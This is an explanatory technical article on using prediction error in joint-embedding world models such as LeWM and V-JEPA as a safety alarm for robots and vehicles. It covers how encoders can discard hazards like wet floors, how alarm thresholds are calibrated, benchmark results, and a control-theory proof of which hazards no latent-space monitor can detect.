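# Prediction error in latent space when the encoder discards safety-relevant detail

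## How does a joint-embedding world model measure surprise?

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent, such as a robot or a driving system, will observe next, usually given the action the agent is about to take. A joint-embedding world model predicts a short list of numbers that summarises the next camera frame, rather than the frame itself. When the frame arrives, the model summarises it in the same way and compares the two lists. Researchers call the difference surprise. A large difference suggests that something has happened that the model's training did not prepare it for, which makes surprise a natural candidate for a safety alarm.

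A delivery robot is driving down a hospital corridor where a cleaner has just mopped one stretch of the floor, leaving it slightly glossier than the rest. In the recordings used to train the robot's model, gloss made no difference to what happened next, and the network that summarises camera frames gives wet and dry floors the same numbers. The model predicts the numbers for an ordinary corridor and then receives them, so its surprise stays at the usual level while the robot's wheels roll onto a surface where they may not grip.

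### The two networks and the loss

The design comes from a position paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which named it the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its two main parts are an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera frame, into a vector of numbers called a latent state, or embedding. The predictor forecasts the next latent state from the current one and from the action, if there is one. Training does not include reconstructing images from latent states.

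*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small joint-embedding world model, LeWM, trained from raw pixels on simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. Its encoder has about 5 million parameters and reduces a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, some 150,000 colour values, to 192 numbers. Its predictor has about 10 million parameters and uses up to three past latent states. The action enters at every layer of the predictor, and its influence starts at zero and grows during training. This action conditioning matters for surprise because a model without it could not anticipate how the view changes when the robot itself turns.

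Write $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $z_t$ for the latent state. Then

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t),$$

and LeWM's training minimises

$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the next frame. If latent states had only two numbers, and the predictor gave (2.0, 0.5) while the encoder gave (2.0, 0.9), the term would be 0.4 squared, or 0.16. The second term is computed over a batch $Z$ of latent states and has a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1. It guards against a failure called collapse, described below. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor together to lower the sum.

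After training, the same distance serves as the surprise score. The robot's computer forecasts the encoding of the next frame, encodes that frame when it arrives, and measures the distance between the two. This distance is called latent surprise, and its exact form varies. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, sum absolute differences instead of squares and forecast several frames at once. To score a whole clip, they found that averaging the surprise scores worked better for comparing two nearly identical videos, while taking the maximum worked better for judging a video alone, because the average also rises with the general complexity of the scene. This baseline surprise is large compared with the difference an impossible event makes. In their test of whether objects persist when hidden, impossible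 videos had an average surprise of 0.57 and possible ones 0.56, with standard deviations above 0.01 in both groups.

The score also depends on what the encoder receives. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026), a JEPA for driving receives the position, velocity, heading and type of up to 21 road users, and its surprise score is the mean squared error over 512 latent dimensions. The input does not include the road surface, so a wet road could affect the score only by changing how vehicles move.

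### Why the designers want detail discarded

A model that predicts pixels has to account for everything in the picture. LeCun objects that much of a picture is unpredictable in principle, such as the texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind, or the ripples on a pond. A network that must predict these details spends capacity on a task it cannot do. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, make the same argument with blades of grass, and Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, extends it to lighting differences and image-compression artefacts, which change hundreds of pixels without changing the scene's meaning. A JEPA can avoid this problem because its encoder may give all arrangements of the leaves the same latent state.

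The same argument applies to alarms. A pixel-level error score rises whenever wind moves the leaves. If an operator sets the alarm threshold high enough to ignore the wind, the alarm will also miss other events that raise the score by the same amount. Dropping the leaves from the latent state lowers the background error, which makes a real anomaly easier to detect.

Surprise can also be measured in pixel space. Garrido and colleagues compared their model with VideoMAEv2, a video network that predicts missing image patches directly, and computed its surprise with the same formula, using pixel values in place of latent states. DreamerV3, a widely used world model for reinforcement learning, has a latent state but also trains a decoder to rebuild the image from it, which pushes the encoder to keep visible detail. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) measures surprise in models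 of this type as the divergence between two probability distributions over the next latent state, one formed before the new frame arrives and one after. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, places all these designs on a spectrum from pixel reconstruction to states that keep only information relevant to reward or to cause and effect, with JEPAs in the middle.

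Some experimental evidence supports leaving reconstruction out. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWM, its success rate on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, fell from 96% to 86%. However, the 86% figure has a spread of 7.5 points, and the task measures planning, so the drop is little evidence of how well surprise would work as an alarm. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) reports the opposite ordering in an even simpler setting with linear dynamics, where a type of predictive autoencoder (a network that also reconstructs its input) outperformed a JEPA. The case against reconstruction therefore rests more on LeCun's argument than on settled results.

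If the encoder maps a set of possible outcomes to one latent state, all of them receive the same prediction error. LeCun's paper says this explicitly and counts it as a benefit, which it is when the outcomes differ only in irrelevant details such as the leaves on a tree. In its example, a car approaches a fork in the road, and the details to ignore are the trees beside the road and the texture of the sidewalk. But ice changes the texture of a sidewalk, so an encoder that ignores texture could miss it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the aim as preserving important details and ignoring irrelevant ones, but neither term of LeWM's loss measures importance. According to LeCun, the architectures of the encoder and predictor implicitly determine what the model can predict and what it leaves out. His paper does suggest adding training targets that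 favour information relevant to a task, but someone would have to choose those targets.

### Why prediction alone leads to collapse

The prediction term has a trivial solution in which the encoder and predictor both output the same vector for every frame, making the loss exactly zero. This works because, as *Predictive Closure* (2026) points out, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. A pixel model does not have this solution because its target is the image itself, which training cannot change.

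In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) distinguish two forms of collapse. In total collapse (their "complete collapse"), all inputs get nearly the same latent state. In dimensional collapse, the latent states still vary, but only along a few of the available directions.

Several methods help prevent this collapse. V-JEPA 2, Meta's large video model, computes its targets with a second encoder whose weights are a moving average of the first one's. The second encoder receives no training signal, so the first cannot lower the loss by directly moving the target towards the forecast. Maes and colleagues object that this recipe does not, in general, minimise any well-defined objective. Its protection is also limited in practice. Garrido and colleagues stopped their training schedule early because too low a learning rate would have let the encoders partially collapse. VICReg instead adds penalties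 on the latent states themselves. Its variance penalty applies when any coordinate varies too little across a batch, and its covariance penalty applies when two coordinates carry the same information. PLDM, an earlier world model that trains its encoder from pixels, builds on these penalties and has seven loss terms to balance. DINO-WM freezes an encoder that other researchers had already trained on images, and trains only the predictor. This prevents the encoder from collapsing during this training, but also from learning distinctions it lacked at the start.

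LeWM uses SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced to replace such recipes with a single penalty. The aim is to make the latent states in a batch look like draws from an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg picks $M$ random directions $u^{(m)}$ (1,024 in LeWM), projects the batch onto each, and checks every resulting set of single numbers against the standard bell curve:

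$$\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \int w(t)\,\bigl|\varphi_m(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\bigr|^2\,dt.$$

Here $\varphi_m$ is the characteristic function of the projected numbers, which fully determines their distribution, $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of the standard Gaussian, and $w(t)$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that matches the Gaussian in every direction is the Gaussian. A collapsed encoder does badly on this test. For example, if all its outputs are zero, $\varphi_m(t)$ equals 1 for every $t$, and the integral is well above its minimum.

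The guarantee holds for infinitely many directions and the full distribution, but training uses finite batches. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 latent states that had 64 dimensions but occupied only 48 or 32 of them, then adjusted the batches to make SIGReg as small as possible. The underlying statistical test accepted all of the 48-dimensional batches and 90% of the 32-dimensional ones as Gaussian. Larger batches helped the test detect the unused dimensions, but more directions did not. Training also pushes SIGReg down, and the trained LeJEPA encoders that Das and Chaudhari measured used far fewer dimensions than they had. They did not test LeWM, but by their analysis the penalty discriminates less well with smaller batches and more dimensions, and LeWM trains with batches of 128 in 192 dimensions. SIGReg therefore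 protects well against total collapse but less well against dimensional collapse.

SIGReg pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution but does not constrain what the coordinates represent. The corridor robot's encoder could fill all 192 dimensions with positions, angles and wall colours, satisfy the penalty completely, and still have no coordinate for whether the floor is wet.

### Three reasons for a low score

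Suppose the robot drives onto the wet stretch and its surprise stays low. One explanation is that the model correctly predicted the wet floor. In this case, the encoder separates wet floors from dry ones, and the predictor's input included earlier observations of the gloss further down the corridor. Surprise measures how unexpected an observation is, so a hazard that is common in the training data can be dangerous and still produce low surprise.

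Another explanation is that the encoder did not encode the event. If wet and dry floors share a latent state, the forecast is equally far from both, so a wet floor gets the same score as a dry one. An encoder that merges physical states is called lossy, and the set of states it merges is called a fibre. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) describes an encoder that receives one still frame and therefore gives the same latent state to an object moving left and an object moving right through the same position. Even the best possible predictor then issues a single forecast for both, the average of what follows. LeWM's predictor can avoid this problem on tasks where it receives three past frames. A better monitor may not help, because *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes conditions under which no monitor that reads only the encoder's output can detect the missing information.

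The remaining explanation for the low score is collapse, in which all latent states lie close together. All forecasts land near them, so a wet floor, a staircase and a person lying in the corridor all score low.

The score alone cannot separate these cases, and collapse is easier to detect than omission. Collapse shows up in the statistics of a batch, such as the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the latent states use. An omission may not show up there. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) shows that with finite data an encoder can encode noise while its latent statistics look healthy. An engineer can test whether an encoder registers wet floors by encoding matching pictures of the corridor, wet and dry, and comparing the vectors, but this kind of test works only for hazards somebody has thought of.

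### Setting the threshold

To use surprise as an alarm, an operator sets a threshold above which the robot switches to more cautious behaviour. Raw scores have no natural scale, and according to *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), their magnitudes are not comparable across models, so each model needs its own threshold. Operators usually set it from scores recorded during normal operation. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) does this for a robot model, after dividing each prediction error by the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, so that errors count for less where that estimate is high.

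*OA-WAM* (2026) describes a robot-manipulation model that tracks individual objects. To set a threshold, the researchers ran 400 normal episodes, ranked their scores from lowest to highest and took the 381st. If a new normal episode is statistically interchangeable with those 400, its score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. A single score above the threshold triggers a response.

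This procedure limits false alarms but not missed hazards. If the encoder maps wet and dry floors to the same latent state and preserves no other difference between the episodes, the scores on wet floors follow the same distribution as the scores on dry floors. The alarm then sounds on wet floors at most 5% of the time, and only by chance. A nearly collapsed model passes the calibration just as easily, because its threshold shrinks along with its scores.

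## What has latent surprise detected, and what has it missed?

Most tests of latent surprise borrow a method from infant research called violation of expectation. A psychologist shows a baby two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out the other side in one scene, but never reappear in the other. If babies look longer at the scene with the missing ball, they presumably expected the ball to go on existing. For models, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. They average the latent surprise over each video and count the pair as correct if the impossible video has the higher average, so guessing gets half the pairs right.

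Garrido and colleagues compared videos in pairs, which cancels most of what makes one scene harder to predict than another. They needed to do this because an impossible event barely raises their model's surprise above its baseline.

### Physically impossible videos

V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learned from ordinary videos by predicting the latent states of masked parts of the picture. Its training included none of the test videos. In results reported in February 2025, it picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses films of real objects. The pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 did barely better than untrained networks.

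A later comparison weakens this apparently strong evidence for predicting latent states instead of pixels. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) ran the IntPhys test on Cosmos, a video-generation model that predicts in the latent space of an autoencoder. The autoencoder's encoder has to keep enough detail to rebuild the picture. Cosmos scored 85%, against 59% for VideoMAEv2, so a model can do well on IntPhys without an encoder that is free to discard detail.

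The averages also hide large differences between physical principles. Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared its accuracy with that of 20 untrained networks:

| Benchmark | Principle | Trained V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Objects persist when hidden | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Objects move along continuous paths | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
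| GRASP | Objects need support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Dropped objects fall | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Objects persist when hidden | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Objects move along continuous paths | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Objects do not change course by themselves | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| GRASP | Colour constancy, solidity, collision | no significant gain | |
| InfLevel-lab | Objects persist when hidden | 72.1% | 52.5% |
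| InfLevel-lab | Gravity, solidity | no significant gain | |

Solidity and collision involve contact between objects, which matters a great deal to a robot. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model's low frame rate causes the failures, and that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos. On InfLevel-lab, the gravity and solidity tests also depend on an earlier clip that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA cannot use that clip because it processes only three or four seconds at a time.

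None of these explanations covers colour constancy, the principle that objects do not spontaneously change colour. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* reports that a linear classifier can identify which of four appearances a video has from V-JEPA 2's latent states with 98% accuracy, which suggests that V-JEPA 2's encoder keeps colour. If the older model's encoder does too, the weakness may lie in its predictor.

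The V-JEPA scores also somewhat overstate the accuracy an operator could expect from an alarm. To measure the model's best performance, the researchers chose the number of past frames that gave the highest accuracy for each principle. An operator could not do this, because they would not know in advance which kind of violation would occur. However, using a single fixed setting lowered V-JEPA's accuracy only slightly.

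A more serious difference is that a robot sees only one video, with no matching safe version of the same corridor to compare against. On the private IntPhys test set, the largest V-JEPA made errors on fewer than 0.3% of matched pairs. When the researchers scored videos one at a time, the error rose to between 19% and 30%, depending on the physical principle tested. This error is the chance that a random possible video scores higher than a random impossible one, so guessing would give 50%. It reached 44% for objects that break a continuous path while hidden behind something. People are also poor at this task, with errors between 24% and 38%, so V-JEPA's result is respectable as a measure of physical understanding, but V-JEPA would be a weak alarm.

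### Harder scenes

IntPhys 2 keeps the paired design but uses photorealistic scenes and moving cameras, and hides objects for longer. Each scene has four videos. For example, in one video a ball rolls down a path and bounces off a brick, and in another there is no brick and the ball rolls straight on. The other two videos swap these trajectories, which makes them impossible, so a model cannot succeed by always giving one kind of motion a higher surprise score than the other.

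V-JEPA's accuracy fell from 98.3% on the original benchmark to 53.75% on the newer one, the same score as the pixel predictor VideoMAEv2. V-JEPA 2 reached 57.5%, and people reached 96.4%. Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from about a dozen settings, so these figures favour the models. V-JEPA 2 scored 75% on continuous motion with a moving camera but 46% on solidity with a fixed camera, though the subsets are small enough for chance to explain part of the spread. The researchers consider the newer benchmark's heavier demand on memory a likely cause of the drop.

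Training on different videos did not help. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, while three existing models scored between 52% and 54%. They also plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of videos. In both pairs, surprise rose and fell at the same times in the possible and impossible videos, so a little noise could determine which had the higher average. Two pairs judged by eye are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the tiny differences that Garrido and colleagues measured on easier scenes.

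If surprise mostly follows how hard a scene is to predict, a model could pass a violation test for the wrong reason. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* tests for this with rendered videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In half the videos the ball stops at the height of the platform, and in the other half it keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only when the platform is there, and falling further is possible only when there is an opening.

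V-JEPA 2 had higher average error when the ball stopped, both over the opening and on the platform. Over the opening, this looks like successful detection, because a ball can't stop in mid-air. On the platform, it means that average error was lower when the ball passed through the solid surface than when it came to rest on it. A single alarm threshold, set using separate scenes, was right 81% of the time over the opening and 27% on the platform, for an average of 54%. Testing only the opening would have made the detector appear to work, even though it raised a false alarm on every video of a ball landing normally on the platform.

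### Teleported objects and changed colours

The models in those tests receive video but no actions. LeWM also receives actions, and Maes and colleagues measured its surprise in three simulated tasks: Push-T, moving an agent between two rooms (TwoRoom) and moving a cube with a robot arm (OGBench-Cube). They compared an ordinary trajectory with one in which an object abruptly changed colour and one in which objects jumped to random positions. The jumps raised surprise significantly in all three tasks (p < 0.01). The colour changes had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

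Maes and colleagues conclude that LeWM is more sensitive to physical than to visual changes. However, a non-significant effect may still be real, and *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* reports that colour changes raise LeWM's error while the simulated physical state stays the same.

In these tasks, ignoring colour is desirable. A T-shaped block slides the same way whether it is blue or orange, and an alarm that sounded at every repainted wall or change of lighting would soon be useless. But ignoring colour is dangerous when a colour is a warning. Suppose the corridor robot reaches an X-ray room whose lamp has switched from green to red. The change affects only a few dozen pixels, and no object moves. If the encoder discards it, the robot's surprise stays at its usual level as it drives through the door. Colour has no meaning in the simulated tasks, so they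 cannot distinguish an encoder that ignores irrelevant colours from one that ignores all colours.

Real footage does not necessarily make the test harder. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) applies a similar test to clips from outdoor robots, some with synthetic perturbations. The perturbations were evidently easy to spot, since both LeWM and a version trained with depth information reached the ceiling on accuracy. This left the size of the gap in surprise as the only informative measure.

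### Driving scenes and the untrained encoder

The hazards a vehicle meets on the road obey the laws of physics, unlike the impossible events that are convenient for testing. Jaiswal (2026), in *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, tested whether surprise rises in difficult traffic, using 1,322 five-second recordings of real urban driving. A small JEPA received the first half of each recording and predicted the latent state of the second half. The input listed road users' positions, velocities, headings and types, with no camera images. Training included an extra loss for predicting future positions.

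Jaiswal counted 577 of the scenarios as complex because they had labels for features such as unprotected turns, crosswalks or nearby pedestrians. Ranking all the scenarios by the trained model's surprise gave an average precision of 0.512, compared with about 0.436 for a random ranking. Average precision summarises the share of top-ranked scenarios that are complex across all possible cut-offs. The same network with random weights scored 0.489, so it had about 70% of the trained model's advantage over chance.

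Among the 66 scenarios each network ranked most surprising, 65% of the untrained network's were complex, compared with 56% of the trained model's. Jaiswal attributes this difference of six scenarios to sampling variance. The trained model's small overall lead could also be due to chance, since the study compares it with a single random network and gives no error bars for average precision. Jaiswal's better evidence for training is that the trained model stayed ahead from the top 10% of the ranking onwards.

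Of the 58 labels, stopping at a traffic light with no car ahead had the highest average surprise, 2.01, and scenes near several pedestrians had the second lowest, 1.52. A group of people walking steadily or waiting at a kerb is probably easy to predict, but a driver should still slow down for them. Surprise is low here because the prediction is correct, so improving the encoder would not raise it.

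A network with random weights can still detect some differences because its outputs depend on its inputs, so inputs that differ strongly tend to produce different latent states. A scene full of turning vehicles differs from an empty road in so many input values that a random mixture of them may separate the two. A detector may therefore beat chance because of the data and the network's architecture, with little contribution from what the network learned.

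An earlier version of *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (Sánchez Andreu, 2026) reported that an encoder trained on signals from gravitational-wave detectors could recognise worn machinery from its vibrations. On one set of recordings it had an AUC of 0.982, meaning that a late-life recording scored higher than an early-life one 98% of the time. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs had an AUC of only 0.652, so the gravitational-wave training seemed to have taught the first encoder something useful.

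The audit found that the program had probably never loaded the trained weights. The saved file stored them inside a larger structure, and loading that outer structure left almost the whole network at its random starting values. The stored embeddings were around a trillionth of the expected size, which matches a freshly initialised network. The script that produced them is lost, so Sánchez Andreu calls this strong evidence rather than proof. The average strength of the vibration, a single number computed without a neural network, had an AUC of 0.913 on the same recordings.

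This detector measured each embedding's distance from a set of normal embeddings, not prediction error. The lesson also applies to latent surprise, because both scores depend on differences that even a random encoder preserves. Running the same detector with untrained weights, ideally with many random initializations as Garrido and colleagues did, shows how much of the result depends on training. Their untrained networks scored 58% on GRASP's support test, so comparing V-JEPA's result with a 50% baseline would have overstated what it had learned.

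Sánchez Andreu set each alarm threshold so that about 0.1% of normal readings would exceed it. On new recordings from the same machines, the actual false-alarm rate for the apparently untrained encoder ranged from 0.05% to 16.6%.

### Failures on real robots

Robotics studies have produced some of the best detection results, although their scores differ from a JEPA's latent surprise. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre and most often failed by dropping them. They trained a world model only on successful runs and tested two scores, prediction error and the model's uncertainty, meaning the spread of outcomes it forecast before the next frame arrived.

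Uncertainty classified 92.0% of the test runs correctly and prediction error 87.9%, while the reconstruction error of an autoencoder reached only 61%. The test set contained only 16 runs, nine of them failures, and the first two figures each have a spread of 6.4 points, so it is unclear which of those two scores is better. In one recorded failure, the uncertainty rose before the cable fell, which could give an operator time to step in. The uncertainty returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of the camera's view.

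The prediction error in this study is a distance between latent states in the space of NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained autoencoder whose encoder had to keep enough detail to rebuild the image. The world model also received the robot's joint positions, which can reveal a fumbled grip that is hard to see. The study therefore supports monitoring in latent space in general, but gives little information about encoders that are free to discard detail.

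Ward and colleagues also tested their uncertainty score on Push-T. It rose when they recoloured the block and when they reduced the friction under it, whereas LeWM responded only weakly to colour. A plausible reason for the difference is that Ward and colleagues used an encoder built for reconstruction, although the two studies also used different scores. Ward and colleagues warn that the extra sensitivity could cause false alarms from harmless changes, such as a new background colour.

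*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* departs further from the JEPA design. It describes a monitor for a robotic crane that can work from cameras alone but uses the images only to estimate the operator's commands and the positions of the crane's seven joints. The world model predicts those positions, and the main error is the difference between the predicted and estimated positions. A second score tracks whether the crane's underlying dynamics, such as the strength of its motors, seem to have changed.

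The researchers recorded 240 runs, of which 40 included a collision with the payload or cable and 120 a weakened motor. Average precision was 0.93 with accurate motion-capture measurements and 0.77 with cameras alone, compared with 0.17 for a random signal. The dynamics score accounts for much of this robustness to using only cameras. A comparable model that used prediction error alone fell from 0.84 to 0.41 when it switched to cameras. Prediction error was better at catching collisions, while the dynamics score was better at catching mildly weakened motors.

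These are good results on real hardware, but engineers chose in advance which quantities the monitor would track. A person standing under the payload changes none of the seven joint values, so the error could rise only after contact. The researchers also removed recordings in which something blocked a camera or the payload left the frame. That was reasonable for a test of mechanical faults, but it excluded cases in which the monitor lacks the information it needs.

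### Which violations the tests include

Most of this evidence similarly comes from changes to properties the encoder keeps. Teleporting an object changes its position, which LeWM's encoder keeps. When Maes and colleagues trained linear models to estimate physical quantities from LeWM's latent states on Push-T, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.97 for the agent's location and 0.99 for the block's, but only 0.90 for the block's angle. In the cube task, images decoded from LeWM's predictions did not fully preserve the angle of the robot's gripper, so a sudden change in that angle would have been a harder test than teleporting an object.

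The standard violations also involve objects large enough for a viewer to follow, because researchers need events that people agree are impossible. A wet floor, a frayed cable or a faint warning lamp is physically possible and may occupy little of the image. High accuracy on vanishing balls therefore does not indicate how often a monitor would catch such hazards.

A failed test is also hard to interpret if it reports only surprise. The encoder may have dropped the event, the predictor may have forecast it badly, or ordinary variation between scenes may have hidden it. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* recommends checking separately whether a classifier can read the event from the latent state. On IntPhys 2, such a classifier told possible from impossible videos 58% of the time for V-JEPA 2 and 49% for a pixel-predicting model. V-JEPA 2's encoder therefore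 keeps a little of the relevant information, and part of its failure on that benchmark may have a cause other than lost information. If the classifier cannot find a hazard at all, prediction error might still reveal it through its effects on things the encoder does keep.

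## Can an ignored hazard ever register as prediction error?

An ignored hazard can register as prediction error if it later changes something the encoder keeps. The corridor robot's encoder may ignore a wet floor, but if the wheels slip, the camera's view shifts less than the predictor forecast and prediction error rises. If a hazard never has such an effect, it cannot affect prediction error. Most real hazards probably have visible effects eventually, so in practice it matters a lot how soon those effects appear.

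### Same latent states, same readings

Write $x$ for the full physical state of the robot and its surroundings, and $\Phi(x)$ for the latent state that the camera and encoder together assign to it. The fibre of a latent state $z$ is the set of all physical states that produce it:

$$\Phi^{-1}(z) = \{x : \Phi(x) = z\}.$$

If the encoder ignores gloss, a corridor with a wet floor and the same corridor with a dry floor map to the same latent state, so they lie on one fibre. The water may still become detectable, because two physical states that share a latent state now can produce different ones a second later. *Latent Safety Filters*, a control-theory paper from October 2026, therefore compares whole histories. It defines two starting states as indistinguishable if they lead to identical latent states at every later moment. The controller in this setting receives only latent states, so it also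 takes identical actions in both histories.

Any monitor that works from latent states and actions must then give the same reading in both cases. Latent surprise is such a monitor because it compares the next latent state with a forecast made from earlier latent states and actions. The same is true of an uncertainty estimate, a classifier trained on latent states, or a monitor that uses the full history of latent states and actions since the robot was switched on.

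In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) call a fibre contaminated if the same action is safe from one of its states and hazardous from another. A filter that reads only the latent state and the action must be wrong about one of those two states. They also distinguish information the encoder drops from information the sensor never recorded. Gloss on a floor is visible in the camera frames, so a second encoder reading the same frames could recover it. No encoder could recover the temperature of a pan from frames that do not show it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this example on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*.

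### A failure that leaves no trace

To show how bad this can get, *Latent Safety Filters* constructs a system with only two numbers, a visible coordinate $x_1$ and a hidden coordinate $x_2$:

$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -a\,x_2 + b\,x_1.$$

The dots denote rates of change and $u$ is the control input. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$, so the latent state is $z = x_1$. The coefficient $c$ sets how strongly the hidden coordinate $x_2$ affects the visible coordinate $x_1$, and $b$ sets how strongly $x_1$ affects $x_2$. On its own, the hidden coordinate decays if $a$ is positive and grows if $a$ is negative. The function $h = 1 - x_1 - \ell x_2$, with $\ell$ positive, measures safety, and the system has failed once $h$ drops below zero.

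Suppose there is no leak ($c = 0$) and the hidden coordinate grows. A latent model that predicts $\dot x_1 = u$ is then exactly right. In continuous time, the residual, the true rate of change of the latent state minus the predicted rate, serves as latent surprise. Here it is always zero.

Some illustrative numbers make the failure concrete. Let the hidden growth rate be 1 per second ($a = -1$), with $b = 0$, $\ell = 1$ and no control input, and start the visible coordinate at 0. If the hidden coordinate also starts at 0, nothing moves and safety stays at 1 forever. If it starts at 0.01, it grows as $0.01e^t$, and safety is

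$$h(t) = 1 - 0.01e^t,$$

which reaches zero after $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 seconds. The visible coordinate stays at 0 in both histories, the control input is 0 in both, and the residual is 0 throughout. One system has failed by then while the other is as safe as it was at the start.

The paper's impossibility result concerns certificates, which are functions of the latent state that never overstate the true safety of any physical state the system can reach. In the example, a certificate's value at $z = 0$ would have to be at most $1 - 0.01e^t$ for every $t$. No finite number is that low, so no certificate exists. A corollary shows that no runtime monitor computed from past and present latent states and actions can distinguish the failing history from the safe one. This includes the residual, which is computed from those same inputs.

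Three facts together rule out a certificate. The hidden coordinate is unobservable because it never affects the latent state, and unstable because it grows by itself. The safety value $h$ can also fall without limit along the fibre, where the latent state is constant.

The last property is necessary. Suppose safety depends on $\tanh(x_2)$, which never exceeds 1, instead of on $x_2$ itself. With $\ell = 0.5$, the hidden coordinate can then lower safety by at most 0.5, so a controller that keeps $x_1$ below 0.5 is safe for every value of the hidden coordinate, and a certificate exists again. The monitor still cannot detect the hidden coordinate, and the residual is still zero. The protection comes from assuming the worst about the hidden coordinate, which prevents the controller from using values of $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1.

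### What a small leak changes

Now let the hidden coordinate leak into the visible one with $c = 0.1$, and keep everything else the same. There is still no feedback to the hidden coordinate, so it grows as before, but the visible coordinate slowly drifts:

$$x_1(t) = 0.001\,(e^t - 1), \qquad h(t) = 1.001 - 0.011\,e^t.$$

The system fails after $\ln 91$, or about 4.5, seconds. A model that omits the leak predicts that the visible coordinate will stay constant, so the residual is the whole drift rate, $0.001e^t$. The residual crosses a threshold of 0.05 after 3.9 seconds, about 0.6 seconds before failure, but doesn't reach 0.1 until 4.6 seconds, after the system has failed.

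The strength of the leak largely determines whether the warning is useful:

| Leak $c$ | Time of failure | Residual at failure | Alarm set at 0.05 | Alarm set at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 s | 0 | never sounds | never sounds |
| 0.01 | 4.6 s | 0.010 | 1.6 s after failure | 2.3 s after failure |
| 0.1 | 4.5 s | 0.091 | 0.6 s before failure | 0.1 s after failure |
| 1 | 3.9 s | 0.505 | 2.3 s before failure | 1.6 s before failure |

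At the moment of failure the residual is close to $c/(1+c)$, so an alarm with a threshold above that goes off too late. Starting the hidden coordinate at a smaller value hardly helps, because it delays the alarm and the failure by almost the same amount.

Each halving of the threshold brings the alarm forward by $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 seconds, and with $c = 0.1$ a threshold of about 0.012 would give two seconds' warning. But the example has no background error, and real models have plenty. In the falling-ball test from *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, the threshold flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips. An operator who lowered such a threshold to catch faint leaks would get even more false alarms.

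A monitor could also calculate the hidden coordinate from the visible one, as $(\dot x_1 - u)/c$. Control engineers call a device that does this an observer. Dividing by $c$ multiplies any noise in the measured drift by ten when $c = 0.1$ and by a hundred when $c = 0.01$, so a weak leak is hard to use even when the engineer knows exactly how it works.

The example also assumes that the predictor has never learned about the leak. If the training data contained similar drifts, a predictor that receives several past latent states could forecast them, and prediction error would stay low, as it does for any familiar hazard. A classifier trained on sequences of latent states could still detect the hazard from the drift.

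### What can happen to discarded detail

As LeCun argued, much of the detail an encoder discards is harmless to lose. Changing a poster on a corridor wall doesn't affect safety, so the encoder can map the scenes before and after the change to the same latent state without losing anything relevant to safety.

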